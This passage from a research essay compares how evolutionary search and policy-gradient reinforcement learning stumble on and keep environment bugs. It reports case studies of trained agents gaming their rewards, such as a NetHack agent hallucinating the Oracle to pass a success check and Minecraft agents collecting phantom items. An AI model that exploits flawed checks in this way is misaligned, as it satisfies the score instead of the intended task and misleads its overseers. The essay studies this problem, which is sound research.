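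Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some of the other circuits scored well with weak signals whose frequency fluctuated rapidly, and Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were radios amplifying waves from nearby PCs. The tracks on the printed circuit board acted as an aerial. This is closer to a reward loophole than to an environment bug, since nothing in the hardware malfunctioned and the score explicitly rewarded amplification.

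Other circuits came to depend on the laboratory equipment. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby workbench was unplugged from the mains.

Bird and Layzell present the radio as an achievement because evolution had built a sensor that no one specified. They argue that this is practically impossible in a simulation, where a programmer must decide in advance how an agent and its surroundings can interact. A simulator without radio waves can't produce a radio, but programmers do not always know which interactions they have written. For example, they unintentionally let a swimmer gain energy by twitching and made a wall climbable by wiggling.

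### Fireballs in a learned copy of Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent in a simulator made from a neural network. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a level of the shooting game Doom where the player tries to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. One network learned to compress the images. A second learned to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. Together they simulated the game, and a small controller learned to play entirely within that simulation.

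CMA-ES trained the controller's 1,088 weights. This evolution strategy samples more widely along directions of change that have worked well. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 in the real game counts as solving the level.

In early experiments, the controller moved in ways that kept the monsters from shooting during some episodes. If a fireball began to form, the controller could move in a way that made it disappear, which is not possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the learned model is unreliable in situations unlike those in its training recordings, and that a controller can earn a high score by entering such situations. Their controller also received the model's hidden state, the internal numbers the model uses to keep track of the game. They compare this to giving a player access to the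 game engine's memory.

They made the model noisier so that it would be harder to exploit. It predicts a range of possible next moments and draws one at random, and a setting called temperature (τ) controls how random the draw is. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each over 100 episodes of the real game. The table gives means and standard deviations in time steps.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
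|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, controllers scored almost perfectly in the learned game but slightly worse than random play in the real one. Raising the temperature added noise, which made exploits harder to find, but at 1.30 the learned game had become so difficult that scores in the real game fell too. The controller that did best in the real game had scored less than half the maximum during training.

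Of those two low-temperature results, the one at 0.10 is weaker evidence of an exploit than it looks. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the monsters in that version don't shoot, whatever the player does, because the model never switches to the outcomes in which fireballs form. Almost any policy would get a near-perfect score there, so the optimizer did not have to find anything. The disappearing fireballs are a better example of a bug that the optimizer had to search for, though the table does not separate their effect from the effect of monsters that never fire.

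Ha and Schmidhuber treat this as a weakness of training in a learned model, and their explanation is not specific to evolution. Policy-gradient training in the same model would have rewarded the policy for exploiting the same errors.

### Conditions that the cases share

In nearly all of these experiments, evolution used a single score for each trial, with no information about how the candidate got it. If the simulator briefly threw a jumper into the air, that height could count as its score. But the basic policy-gradient formula also uses the return of the whole episode, so it would have reinforced the actions before the throw.

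The scores also did not penalise physically implausible behaviour. Feldt's came closest, because it penalised excessive force. But the scoring code took the force from the simulator, so the overflow that hid the force also removed the penalty.

Another common factor was simplified physics that took little compute. One of Feldt's published runs evolved 1,000 programs for 200 generations and tested each on 25 simulated landings, or about five million landings in total. At that scale, researchers have good reason to accept a crude simulator, and nobody can watch more than a tiny fraction of the trials. Reinforcement learning researchers face the same pressure because their agents also need a lot of practice.

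These conditions help explain the exploits, but they would make exploits more likely under either method. The methods differ more clearly in what they can change. Cheney's team and Sims evolved bodies, Feldt evolved programs and Layzell evolved circuits, whereas standard policy-gradient training changes only how an agent chooses its actions. NERO, the tic-tac-toe player and the Doom controller allow a fairer comparison, because there evolution trained neural networks to act, which policy gradients could also have done.

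### What the stories leave uncounted

Lehman and colleagues collected their cases by asking for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists, so their request was unlikely to reach many people who trained agents with policy gradients.

The number of stories a field produces depends on several things:

$$\text{stories} = N \times b \times s \times r$$

where N is the number of training runs, b is the share of runs that exploit a bug, s is the chance that someone spots the exploit and r is the chance that they report it. Only b bears on whether evolution finds bugs more readily. If evolution had twice as many stories as policy-gradient training, its researchers might simply have been twice as willing to tell them.

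Both s and r are probably far from 1. Feldt became suspicious because his programs were too good too soon, and anyone watching Cheney's robots could see them vibrating, but an exploit that raised a score by 5 percent might never attract attention. Lehman and colleagues say that papers usually leave these episodes out, partly because they distract from the research question and partly because journals expect only the final, successful experiment. They suggest surveying researchers about how often their algorithms surprise them. A survey covering both fields, with questions about the number of runs, would be more useful here than another collection of anecdotes.

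The wider collection by Dharna and colleagues gives no rates either, although 16 of its accounts are newly documented and first-hand.

None of the accounts above includes a policy-gradient agent trained on the same simulator. The closest comparison in the 2018 collection is in lens design. A 1991 paper used a non-evolutionary optimizer to identify two families of designs as probably the best possible. In 2008, Christian Gagné and colleagues used evolution to find a design that scored twice as well, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Nothing in the specification ruled this out, so evolution had found a reward loophole that the earlier search apparently missed. However, computers had become faster in the 17 years between the two searches, and the first search didn't use policy gradients.

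## Bugs that reinforcement learning exploited in games and simulators

Agents trained by reinforcement learning have also exploited environment bugs. Most of the cases below appear in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection by Dharna and colleagues. It is a sequel to the 2018 collection on digital evolution, and Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both. Researchers across machine learning were invited to submit stories, especially ones that "could be seen as unsafe", such as those about hacked reward functions. Like the earlier collection, the sequel is therefore a poor guide to how often exploits happen.

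Reinforcement learning includes value-based agents such as Rainbow as well as policy-gradient agents, so only the policy-gradient cases are directly relevant to the comparison with evolution.

| Case | Training method | Policy gradient? | What the agent exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack, finding the Oracle | PPO with an extra reward from a language model | Yes | Bug in the success check |
| Minecraft, crafting tools | Phasic policy gradient, after imitating human play | Yes | Bug in how the game and reward code register items |
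| Hide-and-seek | PPO | Yes | Bugs in the physics simulator |
| StarCraft II battles | Not named | Unclear | Bug at the edge of the controlled area |
| Montezuma's Revenge | PPO, starting from points in a human demonstration | Yes | Probably an ordinary feature of the game |
| Humanoid sliding on its hips | PPGA | Partly | No bug, but a gait the researchers thought impossible |

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents pushed ramps through the walls of their simulated playground and rode around on top of boxes. In the best-known story of this kind, a boat in the game CoastRunners circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. That case does not count here because the boat exploited a loophole in the reward rather than a bug in the game.

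### The hallucinated Oracle

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game that generates a new dungeon for every player. In one standard research task, the agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle, a character several levels down, and nothing for anything else. In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues trained agents on this task with PPO. Because an untrained agent almost never reaches the Oracle, they added a second reward for things that looked like progress.

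They built it from the short messages that NetHack displays, such as "The door opens." They showed pairs of messages to a language model, Llama 2, and asked which one suggested better play. They then trained a small network on half a million of these pairs to give each message a rating, r. An agent that triggered a message with a rating in the top half received

$$r_{\text{extra}} = \frac{r}{N^3}$$

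where N is the number of times the message had appeared in that episode. A second appearance therefore paid an eighth as much as the first, which encouraged agents to make new things happen.

With both rewards, the agent completed the task in about 30 percent of episodes, though Dharna and colleagues report 40 percent. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But Klissarov and colleagues found that the agent almost never left the first level.

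Instead, the agent survived for thousands of turns until it found a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other creatures. The agent then approached a monster and avoided attacking it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The success check only tested whether a character that looked like the Oracle was nearby, so it marked the task complete.

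The environment bug was in the evaluation program's success check; NetHack itself worked as its designers intended. PPO adjusted the policy throughout, so this is a clear case of policy-gradient training exploiting such a bug.

But PPO needed help to find the exploit. Agents made no progress when trained on the task reward alone or with any of three standard bonuses for reaching unfamiliar situations. Klissarov and colleagues also tried rewarding every message equally. That failed too, so finding the exploit depended on the language model's preferences as well as on extra reward.

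According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers speculated that their extra reward made the search more powerful and exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. That is plausible, but the reward may also have pushed the agent toward this particular exploit. The highest-rated messages include several about killing weak monsters and two that offer the player a corpse to eat, so the agent could be rewarded for killing and eating long before it first hallucinated an Oracle.

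The researchers also removed a restriction in the game's standard interface that prevents agents from eating most of the items they carry. This change may not have mattered, since the agent ate the mold's corpse right after killing it, but it is another difference from earlier studies in which agents missed the bug.

A further experiment makes it hard to attribute the exploit to PPO or to exploration in general. Klissarov and colleagues reworded their instructions to the language model without intending to change the meaning. For example, they asked it to comment on its uncertainty and called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions". With the same optimizer, game and bug, an agent trained with the resulting reward went down through the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle.

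They also closed the bug by requiring the agent to be sober when it met the Oracle. Agents trained with the original instructions could still complete this version, though less often. The same training method could therefore find the intended solution, and the agent had learned the exploit instead because training reached it first or because it earned reward more reliably.

### Phantom crafting in Minecraft

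In Minecraft, players collect materials and make tools, which they use to collect better materials. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) wanted an agent to do this with an ordinary mouse and keyboard, choosing 20 actions a second. Learning from scratch was close to hopeless, because collecting one wooden log takes 60 consecutive attack actions even when the player is already facing a tree. An agent that attacks at random half the time has a (1/2)^60 chance of doing this in 60 actions, or about one in a billion billion.

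The team therefore began by training a network to imitate people. They paid contractors to play while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements, and used 1,962 hours of this play to train a second network to infer a player's actions from video. That network labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, and the main network learned to copy the labelled actions. The resulting network, which they call the foundation model, made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. The team then trained it further with phasic policy gradient, a close relative of PPO, and rewarded it for obtaining items on the way to better tools.

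Members of the team described this exploit to Dharna and colleagues. Clicking on an item in Minecraft's recipe book starts laying out its ingredients. If the player closes the inventory before the ingredients appear, the item itself can show up in the inventory, even though the player hasn't crafted it or used any ingredients. The player can't use the item, but the reward code counted it as obtained, so the agent learned to collect rewards this way.

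This exploit lowered the agent's reward in the long run. A phantom crafting table gives a reward once, but the agent needs a real one to make a wooden pickaxe, and it needs a pickaxe to reach the items that come later. The researchers suspected that phantom crafting was the main reason agents that started from the foundation model failed to learn even the steps before the pickaxe.

The problem did not occur when Baker and colleagues started from their early-game model. They describe making such models by training the foundation model further on narrower material, including videos of players' first minutes in a new world, when people repeatedly make crafting tables and simple tools. They attribute the difference to this model's existing ability to craft properly, which meant that training soon reached the larger rewards that require real tools. If the agent later came across the glitch, using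 it would have meant giving up those rewards.

They offered this as a hypothesis, but it fits how policy gradients work. If the model initially produces phantom tables ten times as often as real ones and both earn the same reward, the first updates will reinforce phantom tables about ten times as much. Extra practice at making real tables before reinforcement learning begins can reverse that ratio without changing the algorithm or the bug.

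### StarCraft agents that handed over control

The StarCraft case is a clear environment bug, but it is weak evidence about policy gradients because nobody has named the algorithm involved. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of small StarCraft II battles in which a separate learning agent controls each friendly unit and the game's built-in computer player controls the enemy.

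Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents' rewards rose in the first experiments, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. The team didn't realize until they watched the battles that the units were leaving the controlled area and the built-in player was fighting for them.

The benchmark paper tested four value-based algorithms (IQL, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN) and one policy-gradient method, COMA. Three of the value-based algorithms did much better than COMA across the benchmark, so an early experiment with rising rewards is slightly more likely to have used one of them. But Foerster had also led the work on COMA, so the experiment could have used either kind of algorithm.

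The reward in those experiments may have encouraged this exploit. Foerster recalled that they did not use reward shaping, meaning extra rewards for partial progress. In the published benchmark, the version without shaping gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Agents that act at random will rarely win a coordinated battle, but a unit can leave an area by walking in one direction for long enough. The value-based agents in the published experiments chose all their actions at random at first, and the share of random actions fell to 5 percent over 50,000 steps. With that much random movement, they could plausibly have reached the boundary well before they learned to fight.

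Idle StarCraft units normally shoot back when attacked, without orders from the player. Samvelyan and colleagues had already switched this off for friendly units so that the agents would have to learn for themselves.

Agents in the same benchmark also exploited a loophole in the reward. Some enemy units have shields that recover over time, and the designers had rewarded damage to shields. The agents learned to leave these units alive, let the shields recover and damage the shields again. The game itself worked correctly, and the algorithm is again missing from the account.

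### The returning key in Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms full of traps and collects keys and treasure. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) describes an agent trained to play the game. Others have reported that this agent exploited a flaw in the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console, but the paper does not support that description.

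"Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration" reports that a key reappeared nearly nine minutes into the agent's game because enough time had passed. The agent took the key and continued by a different route from the human player. Salimans and Chen call this "a feature of the game that was unknown to us" and do not mention a fault in the emulator. If the game's programmers made the key return after a delay, the agent found neither a bug nor a loophole, only a feature that the researchers didn't know about. Without evidence that the key behaves differently on a real console, this case should not count as a bug found by policy-gradient training.

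It is still useful for understanding exploration, because PPO alone would have had little chance of getting that far. Random play in Montezuma's Revenge earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen explain the difficulty with a simpler problem, in which an agent walks along a cliff. At each of N positions, one action moves it forward and the other sends it over the edge, and the only reward is at the end. Random play needs roughly 2^N steps to reach the reward, or about a million when N is 20.

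To solve this, the researchers recorded one human game worth 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. They started training the agent near the end of the recording. When at least 20 percent of its attempts matched the human's score from there, the program moved the starting point slightly earlier, and it continued until the agent could play the whole game. In the cliff problem, this reduces the work to the order of N² steps, or about 400 when N is 20.

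The final agent scored 74,500, mostly by following the human's route and collecting more diamonds on the way. It could find the returning key because many training episodes began far into the game, where a small departure from the recording was enough to discover it. This approach does not require PPO. Salimans and Chen list A3C and IMPALA as alternatives, and an evolutionary method could also test its candidates from points along a recording.

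Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so Salimans and Chen could not repeat it to see how much the results varied. As with the Q\*bert bug, the discovery comes from a single run.

### Two robots that moved without their feet

Of the examples Dharna and colleagues give, the two simulated robots described earlier are the closest match between different methods. The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows comes from Antoine Cully and colleagues' 2015 work with MAP-Elites, and the humanoid that slid along on its hips comes from Sumeet Batra and colleagues' 2024 work with PPGA.

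Both searches classified gaits by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, and both teams assumed that a moving robot could not score zero. Batra's team removed the usual height limit to see what PPGA would find. The humanoid immediately fell over, then learned to push itself along with its torso and hands in the air.

The height limit normally ends an episode when the robot's torso drops too low. One reason for the limit is that policy-gradient training evaluates an action by the rewards that follow it. If a robot walks well for ten seconds, falls, and then thrashes about, losing points for wasted energy, those losses would lower the estimated value of the good steps. The limit makes walking easier to learn, but it also ends every attempt to move along the ground before it can succeed. Like the Atari rule that ends an episode at the first death, it can prevent any optimizer from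 finding an exploit.

The pair is a weak comparison of evolution and policy gradients because both used quality-diversity search. Both searched for strange ways to move, which may explain their similar results better than how they updated their policies. A more informative test would remove the height limit and train the same humanoid twice, once with PPO alone and once with MAP-Elites without policy gradients.

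Neither case clearly involves an environment bug. The researchers were wrong about what the robots could do, but a robot can walk on its elbows or slide on its hips without breaking any law of physics. Neither account identifies an error in the simulator.

Dharna and colleagues also pair Sims's evolved creatures, which grew into tall towers that fell over, with similar exploits that David Ha obtained in 2019 using reinforcement learning that adjusted a walker's body as well as its policy. This pair has a different problem, because Ha's method drew random network weights and body dimensions for each trial instead of random actions. By the definitions used here, that puts it closer to an evolution strategy than to PPO.

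### Exploration and starting point

NetHack and Minecraft are the most informative of these cases because the exploit appeared or disappeared when researchers changed the extra reward in NetHack and the network that training started from in Minecraft, rather than the optimizer. If such changes can determine whether PPO or a similar algorithm exploits a bug, a single comparison between an evolved agent and a policy-gradient agent is weak evidence about the optimizers unless both have the same starting point and the same help with exploration.

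Helping an agent explore can make it more or less likely to exploit a bug, depending on whether the help leads it toward the bug or toward the intended solution. The NetHack agent needed extra guidance to survive long enough to find a yellow mold, which made the exploit possible. In Minecraft, the more specialized starting model helped the agent get past the exploit to larger rewards.

The NetHack results also provide the best evidence here for the suspicion that policy gradients overlook bugs. PPO with the task reward alone missed an exploit that was available from the first level of the dungeon. But the exploit requires a long chain of unlikely events, most of which earn no task reward. An evolutionary method would face the same obstacle, since every candidate that failed to hallucinate the Oracle would score zero and selection could not distinguish between them. Klissarov and colleagues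 did not test an evolutionary method, so it remains unknown whether one would have found the bug sooner.

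## How each method comes across a rare exploit

Policy-gradient methods normally explore through action noise, while most evolutionary training of neural networks uses parameter noise, so the two tend to find different behaviour. Action noise changes at every step, so it tends to break up sustained odd behaviour, whereas parameter noise can produce the same odd behaviour throughout an episode.

### The same odd action twenty times

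Suppose a game has a bug that pays out when the player pushes left against a wall 20 times in a row, and the current policy pushes left there with probability 0.1. With action noise the 20 choices are independent, so each attempt succeeds with probability

$$0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}$$

The Q\*bert study limited episodes to 25,000 steps, so such a run could start at nearly 25,000 points in an episode of that length. That raises the chance to at most 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per episode, or about 2 in 10 billion over 800,000 episodes.

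If the noise is in the weights and the network always takes its highest-scoring action, a single draw that lifts "left" above the alternatives at that wall produces all 20 pushes. Canonical ES tests 798 copies per generation, so if one draw in 10,000 did this, it would encounter the bug about once every 13 generations.

The example favors parameter noise in several ways. If the screen changes while the player pushes, the altered network has to prefer left in 20 different situations. The policy-gradient agent's probabilities also change during training, and if ordinary play teaches it to push left with probability 0.9, a run of 20 has a 12 percent chance. Atari agents also usually hold each chosen action for four frames, so a bug that needs 20 frames of pushing takes only five choices, and the chance per attempt rises from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁵. ES depends less on how long each action is held. Salimans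 and colleagues trained it on Pong with actions held for one, two, three or four frames, and it learned about equally fast each time.

Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017), in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, ran an experiment much like this example. Their agent starts near the left end of a row of N positions, where it can earn a reward of 0.001, and must reach the right end to earn a reward of 1. DQN, a value-based algorithm, failed completely with action noise once the row was moderately long, and did clearly better with parameter noise. Their caveat applies equally to the wall. The best strategy in this experiment is always to go right, and they expect random weights to help less where the correct action depends on the situation.

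### One odd action at the right moment

Other bugs need only one odd button press at one moment in the episode. If the policy gives that press a probability of 0.01, action noise triggers the bug about once in 100 episodes. The weights have not changed, so the agent plays the rest of the episode about as well as usual.

A network that always takes its top action will never press the button until its weights change. If its usual action would have a probability of 0.9 under a softmax, that action's score is ahead of the odd one's by

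$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.01} \approx 4.5$$

and the noise has to close the whole gap. The network uses the same weights for every screen, so a change this large at one moment will often alter its choices at many others. Suppose the moment comes after 200 decisions, and the altered network makes a fatal mistake at 5 percent of them. Only about one such copy in 30,000 survives long enough to press the button. With fatal mistakes at 1 percent of decisions, 13 percent of copies survive, so the answer depends heavily on how much damage the change does elsewhere.

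Language models provide some evidence that helpful weight changes do damage elsewhere. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested 500 random weight changes on seven tasks, including maths, programming and chemistry. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others. Losing some skill at chemistry is very different from losing a life in Q\*bert, but the mechanism is similar.

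Which kind of noise is more likely to find a bug therefore depends on the actions needed to exploit it. NERO's robots climbed walls by wiggling repeatedly, which a fixed change to the weights could plausibly sustain. The hallucinated Oracle in NetHack needed a long series of different actions, which neither kind of noise is likely to produce.

The Q\*bert bug, the best-known case, is harder to attribute to one kind of noise. The forum player's recipe, a pause and then a move as the level ends, sounds like one odd action at the right moment, which should favour action noise. But parameter noise could produce a network that always hops around at the end of a level, and that network would get the timing right repeatedly. Nobody has published an analysis of the evolved network that would settle this, so parameter noise is only a possible explanation.

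### Parameters, actions and horizon

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, worked out how the cost of each kind of exploration grows. They asked how many samples a learner needs to get close to a stationary point, meaning weights at which no very small change would noticeably raise the return. Ignoring constants, their upper bounds are

$$\text{parameter noise: } \frac{d^2}{\epsilon^3} \qquad\qquad \text{action noise: } \frac{p^2H^4}{\epsilon^4}$$

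Here d is the number of weights, p is the number of controls the agent sets at each step (such as the motors in a robot's joints), and H is the number of steps in an episode. A smaller ε means getting closer to the stationary point.

Action noise avoids the dependence on d because the learner can use its network to calculate exactly which weight changes make a given action more likely. A method that explores with parameter noise has to find by trial which weights matter. But a learner with action noise has to work out which of its H actions led to the reward, and this gets harder as episodes grow longer.

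If ε is also left out, the two bounds are equal when H is the square root of d/p. With the Q\*bert network's 1.7 million weights and one joystick choice per step, they are equal at about 1,300 steps. Episodes in that study could last 25,000 steps, which would be well within the range that favours parameter noise. This is only a rough guide, because the bounds are worst cases with unknown constants and the analysis assumes continuous controls rather than a joystick.

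Vemula and colleagues' experiments followed the predicted pattern. They first treated handwritten digit recognition as a one-step game, using a network with 21,840 weights. REINFORCE, which uses action noise, learned faster than a random search over weights. They then trained two simulated robots, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, using very small policies and episodes of different lengths. Action noise did better in short episodes and parameter noise did better in longer ones, up to the 200 steps they tested.

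Salimans and colleagues give a reason to think that the number of parameters, d, overstates how hard it is to train large networks with evolution strategies (ES). Duplicating every input to a simple model doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder, and ES behaves the same way once its noise and step size are halved. In practice, they got slightly better results with larger networks.

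The theory also has little direct bearing on bugs. A stationary point can be ordinary play, or a bad strategy that small changes don't improve. The proofs assume that a small change in the weights makes only a limited difference to the return, but with a scoring bug, one move can raise the score from a few thousand points to nearly a million. The bounds suggest that parameter noise copes better with long episodes, but they don't predict that it will find more exploits.

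### Random weights on robots and Atari games

Parameter noise can make a network's behavior too consistent. Some randomly changed Atari networks, for example, pressed the same button whatever was on the screen. Such a network is nearly useless for playing the game but would be ideal for finding the wall bug. Salimans and colleagues added virtual batch normalization to fix the problem, which probably made this extreme exploration rarer.

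Salimans and colleagues also report that ES learned a wide variety of gaits on a simulated humanoid, including walking sideways and backwards. They never saw these gaits with the policy-gradient algorithm TRPO, and they take this as a sign of "qualitatively different exploration behavior". An optimizer that tries stranger movements has more chances to run into a flaw in the physics. But walking sideways is not a bug, and they don't say how many runs of each method they watched.

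Plappert and colleagues found a contrary result when they trained HalfCheetah, a two-legged simulated runner, with DDPG, a relative of policy gradients. With action noise or no noise, the agent soon settled into lying on its back and wiggling forward. With parameter noise, it started the same way but then found a better way to run.

The most surprising evidence for random weights comes from Such and colleagues, who tried random search as well as their GA on 13 Atari games. They generated networks with random weights, tested them and kept the best. Random search beat DQN on 3 games, OpenAI's ES on 3 and the policy-gradient algorithm A3C on 6. The table shows two games where random search did well and two where it did badly.

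| Game | DQN | A3C | OpenAI's ES | Random search | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Zaxxon | 5,363 | 24,622 | 6,380 | 2,538 | 6,180 |

In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving rows of ice to build an igloo and then enters it for a large reward. One random network built the igloo in 17 actions, went straight inside and then repeated this on a harder level. It scored 3,620 points, and its median over 200 more tests with different starts was 3,170, so the score was not just the result of a lucky sequence of moves.

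Such and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Good policies may be unexpectedly common among random networks, and consistent behaviour over a whole episode may make exploration more effective. Gan and Isola found something similar to the first explanation in language models, where a larger share of random weight changes improved accuracy in larger models.

Random search has no parents, offspring or selection between generations, so its successes can't come from anything specifically evolutionary. The scores are not fully comparable, because DQN trained on a fifth as many frames and A3C's tests began from positions in human games. Q\*bert was not among the 13 games, and the Frostbite network was playing the game as intended.

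### Deceptive rewards and novelty search

Evolution also gets stuck. In a maze built by Such and colleagues, a robot earns more reward the closer it gets to the goal in a straight line. That line leads into dead ends, so the robot has to move away from the goal for a while to reach it. DQN, the policy-gradient algorithm A2C, OpenAI's ES and the GA all failed. The GA succeeded only when it ignored the reward and selected for novelty. Many environment bugs may be hidden in the same way. Feldt's landing programs, for example, had to get past heavily penalized forces before reaching ones that the simulator recorded as zero.

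Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added novelty to ES. Their update replaces each copy's score with a mixture:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,wF_i + (1-w)N_i\,\right]\epsilon_i$$

F is the ordinary score, N is the novelty of the copy's behaviour compared with an archive of earlier behaviours, and w sets the balance between them. With w = 1 this is plain ES, and with w = 0 it is pure novelty search. One version fixes w at a half. An adaptive version starts w at 1, lowers it when the best score stops improving, and raises it after a new best score.

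The experiment used a humanoid rewarded for moving forward, with a three-sided enclosure directly in its path. Plain ES walked into the enclosure and stayed there in all ten runs, with a median score of 5.3. Pure novelty search scored 16.5, an equal mixture of reward and novelty scored 31.2, and a version that adapted the mixture during training scored 37.1. When the enclosure was removed and the humanoid was rewarded for distance in any direction, plain ES did best, so searching for novelty lowers performance when the reward isn't misleading.

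In Seaquest, plain ES got stuck at 960 points because the submarine never surfaced for air, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw much the same result. Pure novelty search learned to surface in all five runs but scored only 1,044.5, while an equal mix of the two scored 2,329.7.

Conti and colleagues also ran Q\*bert. Plain ES had a median score of 1,075, and the three novelty versions scored between 1,234 and 1,400. A3C+, a policy-gradient agent with a bonus for rarely seen situations, scored 15,805. These figures count against the idea that evolution explores Q\*bert especially well, but they don't rule out that a run found the scoring bug. Each figure is a median of five runs, so it would not reveal a single run that scored hundreds of thousands of points.

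Whether novelty search leads to a bug depends on how the researchers describe behaviour. For the humanoid, Conti and colleagues used only its final position, so a body part twitching at an impossible speed would count as novel only if it moved the robot somewhere new. For the Atari games, they recorded the console's memory at every step, so a glitch that put unusual values in memory could count as novel before it earned any points. That could lead the search toward bugs that a reward-driven method would miss, though it would favour harmless glitches just as much.

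### Populations, weight noise and rewards for diversity

When people say "evolution" explores well, they often mean one of three separate things: keeping a population, adding noise to weights or rewarding diversity. Random search on Frostbite used only weight noise. OpenAI's ES tests thousands of noisy copies of one set of weights but discards them after each update, so it doesn't maintain separate lines of descent. The GA does maintain them, but it still failed in the maze until novelty replaced the reward.

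Conti and colleagues use the example of a cross-shaped maze to argue for a population of agents. The maze's four arms require swimming, climbing, walking on sand and walking on ice. A single agent tends to forget one skill while learning the next, but a population can have a specialist in each arm. They did not test this. Their novelty methods used five separate agents for the humanoid and three for Atari, but they did not separate the effect of the population from that of novelty, which they left to future work.

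Policy-gradient training can also use all three. Plappert and colleagues added parameter noise to TRPO, DQN and DDPG. Their DQN with parameter noise trained for 40 million frames and beat OpenAI's ES, which trained for a billion, on 15 of 21 Atari games. This kind of exploration therefore does not require an evolutionary update.

*Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the same with language models, where each action is the choice of a token, usually a word or part of one. It builds on GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. The method adds noise to the model's weights, keeps that noise fixed while the model writes its answers, and uses the results to update the original weights. The altered model chooses some tokens more or less often than the original would, so the update is reweighted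 to correct for the difference. On maths problems, this method was more likely than other exploration methods to find at least one correct answer in a large number of attempts.

Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, compare weight noise with raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to make answers more varied. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance but never changes their order, whereas weight noise can make the model's second choice its first. Their best method takes four answers from each of four noise-altered versions of the model and compares all 16. It raised the average maths score of one model from 42.99 to 44.04 and of another from 45.37 to 46.88.

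Their experiments also show how easily weight noise does damage. When they increased the noise variance about tenfold, training collapsed and the score fell to zero. Their method normally adjusts the noise for each weight during training. When they used equal noise on every weight, as in OpenAI's ES, it did worse than ordinary GRPO.

Other researchers have combined evolutionary search with policy-gradient training. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Policy Optimization*, train a population whose members share one network but each have their own "gene", a short list of numbers. A genetic algorithm evolves the population, and a master agent learns by policy gradient from all the members' experience. Mustafaoglu, Pingali and Miikkulainen (2025) used the same name for a different combination of evolved networks and policy gradients, which they tested on Pong and Breakout. *Proximal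 Policy Optimization with Evolutionary Mutations* (2026) keeps a single PPO policy and monitors its diversity to determine when to mutate it.

Some variants of GRPO also reward diversity. *ExTra* (2026) compares each answer with stored earlier answers and adds a bonus for novelty only if the answer is correct. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) groups answers by their general strategy and gives more weight to correct answers that use an uncommon strategy.

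| Method | Noise in the weights | Several separate lines of agents | Reward for diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO or TRPO | No | No | No |
| Random search | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's ES | Yes | No | No |
| GA of Such and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Novelty versions of ES | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TRPO with parameter noise | Yes | No | No |
| GRPO with weight noise | Yes | No | No |
| GRPO in *ExTra* | No | No | Yes |

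These hybrids are designed to improve scores on games, maths and code, not to study environment bugs, but some could make bugs easier to find. *ExTra* and *Rewarding the Rare* count an answer as correct if the checking program accepts it. If a faulty checker accepted a wrong answer, that answer would probably be rare when it first appeared, so it would earn the extra reward meant for original solutions.

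## What each method does with an exploit once it has found one

An agent can find an exploit once and never use it again. The exploit ends up in the trained agent only if the training method keeps it and makes it more common. A genetic algorithm can copy an exploiting network exactly. An evolution strategy blends that network with many other noisy copies of the parent network, and policy-gradient training makes the exploiting actions more likely in small steps.

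### Exact copies in a genetic algorithm

Such et al.'s genetic algorithm copies its best network unchanged into each new generation, so an exploit that works in every episode survives until another network scores higher. If the exploit scores a million points and playing as intended scores 20,000, that may never happen.

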